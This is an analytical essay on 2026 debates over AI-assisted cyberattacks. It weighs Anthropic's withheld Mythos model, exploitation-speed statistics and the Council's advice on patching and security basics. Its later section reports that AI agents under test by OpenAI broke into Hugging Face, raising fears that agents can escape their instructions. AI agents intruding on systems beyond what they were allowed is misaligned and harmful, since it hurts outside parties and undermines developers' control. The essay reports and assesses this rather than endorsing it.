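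The comparison is still partly fair. Both times, a company announced a powerful model, withheld it citing the risk of misuse, and got a lot of attention. Former OpenAI staff also founded Anthropic. But the two companies feared different things. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading or abusive text, and in 2019 nobody could measure how much harm that would do, since it depended on who read the text and believed it. Anthropic feared exploits, which can be tested. Developers could check and repair the OpenBSD flaw, and the British institute could count how many steps of an attack Mythos completed. The release of GPT-2 also didn't show that OpenAI's worry was unfounded, because ANSSI's February 2026 summary describes attackers using later text generators for phishing.

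Anthropic had commercial reasons to impress people. Rumours of a stock-market listing were growing at the time, and it intended to charge Glasswing participants for the model once their credits ran out. Princen told Agence France-Presse that the company preferred to be transparent about the risks. This doesn't settle whether the claims were true. Outside tests matter because a company may issue much the same press release whether it has built something dangerous or is exaggerating.

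Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a mixed conclusion. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The advance in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code someone has already singled out is easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than it seems. The curl result is harder to discount, though curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find.

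The Council never says that Anthropic's claims were false. In the same note it calls AI's progress in finding vulnerabilities "unprecedented", and it doesn't try to estimate how much of the alarm was marketing. It was blunter in *Dependance Day ?* (2026), published in June after the US government had cut non-Americans off from Anthropic's newest models. It wrote that claims of catastrophic danger let a few companies justify tighter control of the technology and its revenues, which limits competition. But it also called Europe's dependence a major vulnerability if it means losing access to models as good at cybersecurity as Mythos.

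The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can exaggerate the danger of something very useful. But they are hard to hold together in this case, because Mythos's ability to find flaws and show that they are exploitable would be useful to attackers as well as defenders.

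## What events from May to December 2026 show about these judgements

Poupard does not appear to have said anything publicly about AI and cyberattacks between May and early December 2026, although he worked at Orange and co-chaired the Council. In June Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, gave a talk in which, according to its description on Dailymotion, she treated Mythos as a wake-up call and described dependency and loss of control as "the new vulnerabilities". In October Hugues Foulon, who runs the group's security subsidiary, Orange Cyberdefense, said that threats were now automated and that defence had to change scale. This resembles what Poupard said in 2024, but it is the company's position, and nobody outside Orange can tell whether he helped shape it.

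Foulon was announcing a partnership with the French AI company Mistral (Boursorama, *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité*, 2026). Orange Cyberdefense gets early access to a version of Mistral's largest model adapted for security work. It wants to use the model to analyse incidents and run penetration tests, in which a customer pays to have its own systems attacked. It promised that experts would remain responsible for every critical action, much as the Council had advised. Choosing a French supplier eases the Council's "sovereignty dilemma" if the model is good enough. Orange Cyberdefense did not rule out partnerships with other AI companies.

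The Council's judgements on patching, security basics and marketing can also be compared with what happened after April.

### How fast attackers use a new flaw

The Council expected attackers to use AI to study published patches and then target everyone who had not installed them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has since published figures showing that in more than 70% of reported cases so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to patch a vulnerability before attackers exploited it (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The share was less than half that in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days, and a little over 50% in 2025 (Saillofest, 2026, *L’IA fait changer d’échelle les menaces cyber*). The IMF attributes the increase partly to AI.

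The percentage is what the IMF calls the "zero-day" rate, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers were already using by the day of disclosure. This differs slightly from what the Council predicted. Someone who attacks before disclosure has learned nothing from a patch, and the first victims could not have protected themselves by updating faster. A rising zero-day rate fits the Council's view that people are finding flaws more quickly, but it provides little evidence about attackers who work backwards from patches.

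Vamvakidis and Wu don't name the data set behind the 70%, and the choice of data set makes a big difference. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 of them in 2025, and attackers had used 28.96% of these on or before the day of publication (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). That is little more than half the IMF's figure for the same year, though VulnCheck's share had also risen, from 24%. Some of these flaws were not true zero-days. Garrity, a researcher at the company, told Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that they had appeared in a public advisory before attackers used them, and only got their official catalogue number afterwards.

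The same problem affects the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created. For each vulnerability, it calculates:

time to exploit = date of first known exploit − date of disclosure

The disclosure date is the day the US National Vulnerability Database published its entry. The exploit date is the earliest date listed in any of several catalogues. An early version of the Clock also counted demonstration code that researchers had posted online, even if nobody had used it in an attack. Epp's project had excluded such code by March 2026.

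The median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021, according to Resilient Cyber. Tom's Hardware reports that the mean fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026.

Some of this fall comes from how the Clock counts. A flaw published in spring 2026 and first exploited in 2029 can't be in the data yet, as the security company StackHawk points out, whereas flaws from 2018 have had eight years to be exploited. This makes recent averages look too short. The early years have the opposite problem, because few people were systematically recording exploitation in 2018. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a long critique by someone who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, raises this objection among others. He counted 89 zero-days for 2024, where the Clock had 320. He thinks the chart mostly reflects skewed data, but admits he can't prove it without the raw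 data.

His most serious objection concerns the disclosure date. Suppose a software maker publishes a warning and a patch on 1 March, attackers strike on 5 March, and the official entry appears on 10 March. Owners had four days to install the patch. The Clock would record an exploit five days *before* disclosure and count the flaw as a zero-day. (The dates are invented.)

StackHawk cites a 2026 average of minus 23 hours and argues correctly that an incomplete year could never push the figure below zero. However, late catalogue entries could, and so could the American government's list of exploited flaws, which records only the day. If the Clock treats such a date as midnight at the start of that day, an exploit that followed an 11 p.m. disclosure on the same day will seem to have come 23 hours before it.

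Even taken at face value, the Clock is weak evidence that AI is responsible. The median fell by a factor of nine between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, it would have reached about two days in 2026, which is roughly the Clock's current figure, although this compares a median with a mean. AI may have kept the decline from slowing, but the Clock can't show whether it did.

StackHawk quotes figures from Google's threat intelligence team that are closer to what the Council had in mind because they count time from the patch's release. Attackers exploited 12% of already-disclosed vulnerabilities within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages presumably cover only flaws that attackers eventually exploited. An owner who takes 30 days to install patches would be too late for more than half of them.

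The IMF and VulnCheck figures support the Council's view that attackers are getting faster, although much of the change came before April 2026 and it is unclear how much of it AI caused. Google's figures show that attackers target owners who are slow to install published patches. None of these figures measures whether security teams can keep up, so they neither confirm nor refute the Council's larger fear that patching will become completely unmanageable.

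### Did the basics still work?

The Council told organisations to apply the security basics immediately instead of waiting for better AI. The Google figures that StackHawk quotes suggest that prompt updates are still worthwhile. If the percentages cover only flaws that attackers used, an owner who installed every patch within a day would have fixed 88% of those flaws before attackers used them, and an owner who took a week would have fixed 71% in time.

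An overstretched team can also choose where to start. Garrity found that attackers most often targeted network edge devices, such as the firewalls between an organisation and the internet, followed by software for managing websites.

The IMF's 70% may seem to make updates pointless, since they are no help against a flaw that has no patch. But the IMF was counting vulnerabilities, not attacks. Suppose attackers exploit ten vulnerabilities in a year. They use seven of them before disclosure, carefully, against 20 organisations each. They use the other three after the patches come out, against 2,000 organisations each. The zero-day rate is 70%, yet only 140 of the 6,140 attacks, or about 2%, involved a zero-day. (These numbers are invented too.)

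Vincent Strubel, who succeeded Poupard at ANSSI, sounded worried in October at the Assises, the meeting where Poupard used to give his yearly speech. He said that AI does not make impossible attacks possible, but makes attacks that often failed succeed almost every time. This wording comes second-hand from an executive at Glimps, which sells detection software, through Le Fil IA's *Le dirigeant de Glimps juge que l'IA rend les cyberattaques quasi certaines* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and the site published without a human reading it first.

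If the report is accurate, Strubel thought the danger lay in familiar attacks becoming more reliable. Basic security practices could still help, depending on why those attacks succeed. One possible reason is persistence. If one attempt against a poorly protected company has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries once will usually fail. But if AI makes attempts easy enough that the attacker can try 60 times, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If good practice cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance of getting in over 60 attempts is only about 6%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which favours the attacker, because defenders may notice the first few dozen.

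The Glimps executive also gave an example of a security rule backfiring. An employer had banned Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so an employee copied work documents to a personal computer to use it there. This is the "shadow AI" that the Council warned about, and the ban made it worse because the documents left the employer's control. The executive proposes scanning every file that an AI agent produces before it enters a company's systems, which is close to what Glimps sells.

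In an open letter of 27 August, more than a hundred technology companies, including the main AI laboratories, had already called for a worldwide mobilisation against AI-assisted attacks, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« On dispose d'une fenêtre limitée »* ("We have a limited window"). If the window is limited, defences may be adequate now but inadequate fairly soon.

Figures on past attacks can't refute a warning about future ones. But some of the companies giving the warning build both the models that worry them and products to defend against those models, which is a reason to discount their urgency somewhat. However, they are also the ones who have seen the unreleased models. Google's figures support the Council's advice on updates. They don't separate attackers who use AI from those who don't, so they don't show how well basic security measures hold up against AI-assisted attacks, or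 for how long.

### Panic, advertising and the Hugging Face intrusion

In April the Council asked people not to panic and suggested that AI companies talk about danger partly to advertise. The two judgements have fared differently since then.

The first judgement has held up fairly well. Campus Cyber's word "pre-crisis" suggests it expected serious strain but did not think a crisis had started. Strubel's reported remark in October was serious, but he was describing familiar attacks that work better. The IMF listed cyberattacks among three growing risks to financial markets, along with a fall in AI-related share prices and rising government bond yields, but noted that markets had remained resilient. Like the Council, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that the most advanced models could speed up both attack and defence. None of these bodies sells AI models, so their concern is harder to dismiss as advertising.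 Their tone also doesn't support the people the Council accused of denial.

The suspicion about marketing looks weaker than it did in April, mostly because, during the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models and data. According to Boursorama, the attack raised new fears about how powerful such tools are and whether they can break free of their instructions.

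The Council had mocked companies for boasting about what their models could do in the wrong hands, but in this case the company that built the agents was running them itself. Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, protects against misuse by criminals, but not against accidents during the developer's own tests.

The intrusion is also poor advertising. A company may profit from a reputation for building powerful agents, but businesses considering giving those agents access to their email and files will be unhappy to learn that some agents broke into another company. And there was an outside victim, whereas in April people had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust.

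The intrusion was not invented for marketing, though investors may find the story exciting, whatever customers think of it. A single intrusion shows little about how dangerous the agents are in general, because the result depended on how well Hugging Face had protected the systems they entered and how much freedom OpenAI had given them.

The episode also changed the French discussion. In February, ANSSI had not identified any AI system able to run every stage of an attack alone. By the end of October, Boero (2026) introduced the views of six experts in *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier* by writing that whether AI can attack alone was no longer a theoretical question. The headline includes the quoted claim that "technically, nothing prevents" an AI from hacking an entire country. This claim is about what is possible and gives no estimate of how likely it is. It is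 the kind of statement the Council had in mind when it asked people to stay calm.

The Hugging Face case counts against reading the Council's note as a reason to think the danger was mostly exaggerated. It does not refute the Council's point about marketing, since a company can advertise a real danger.
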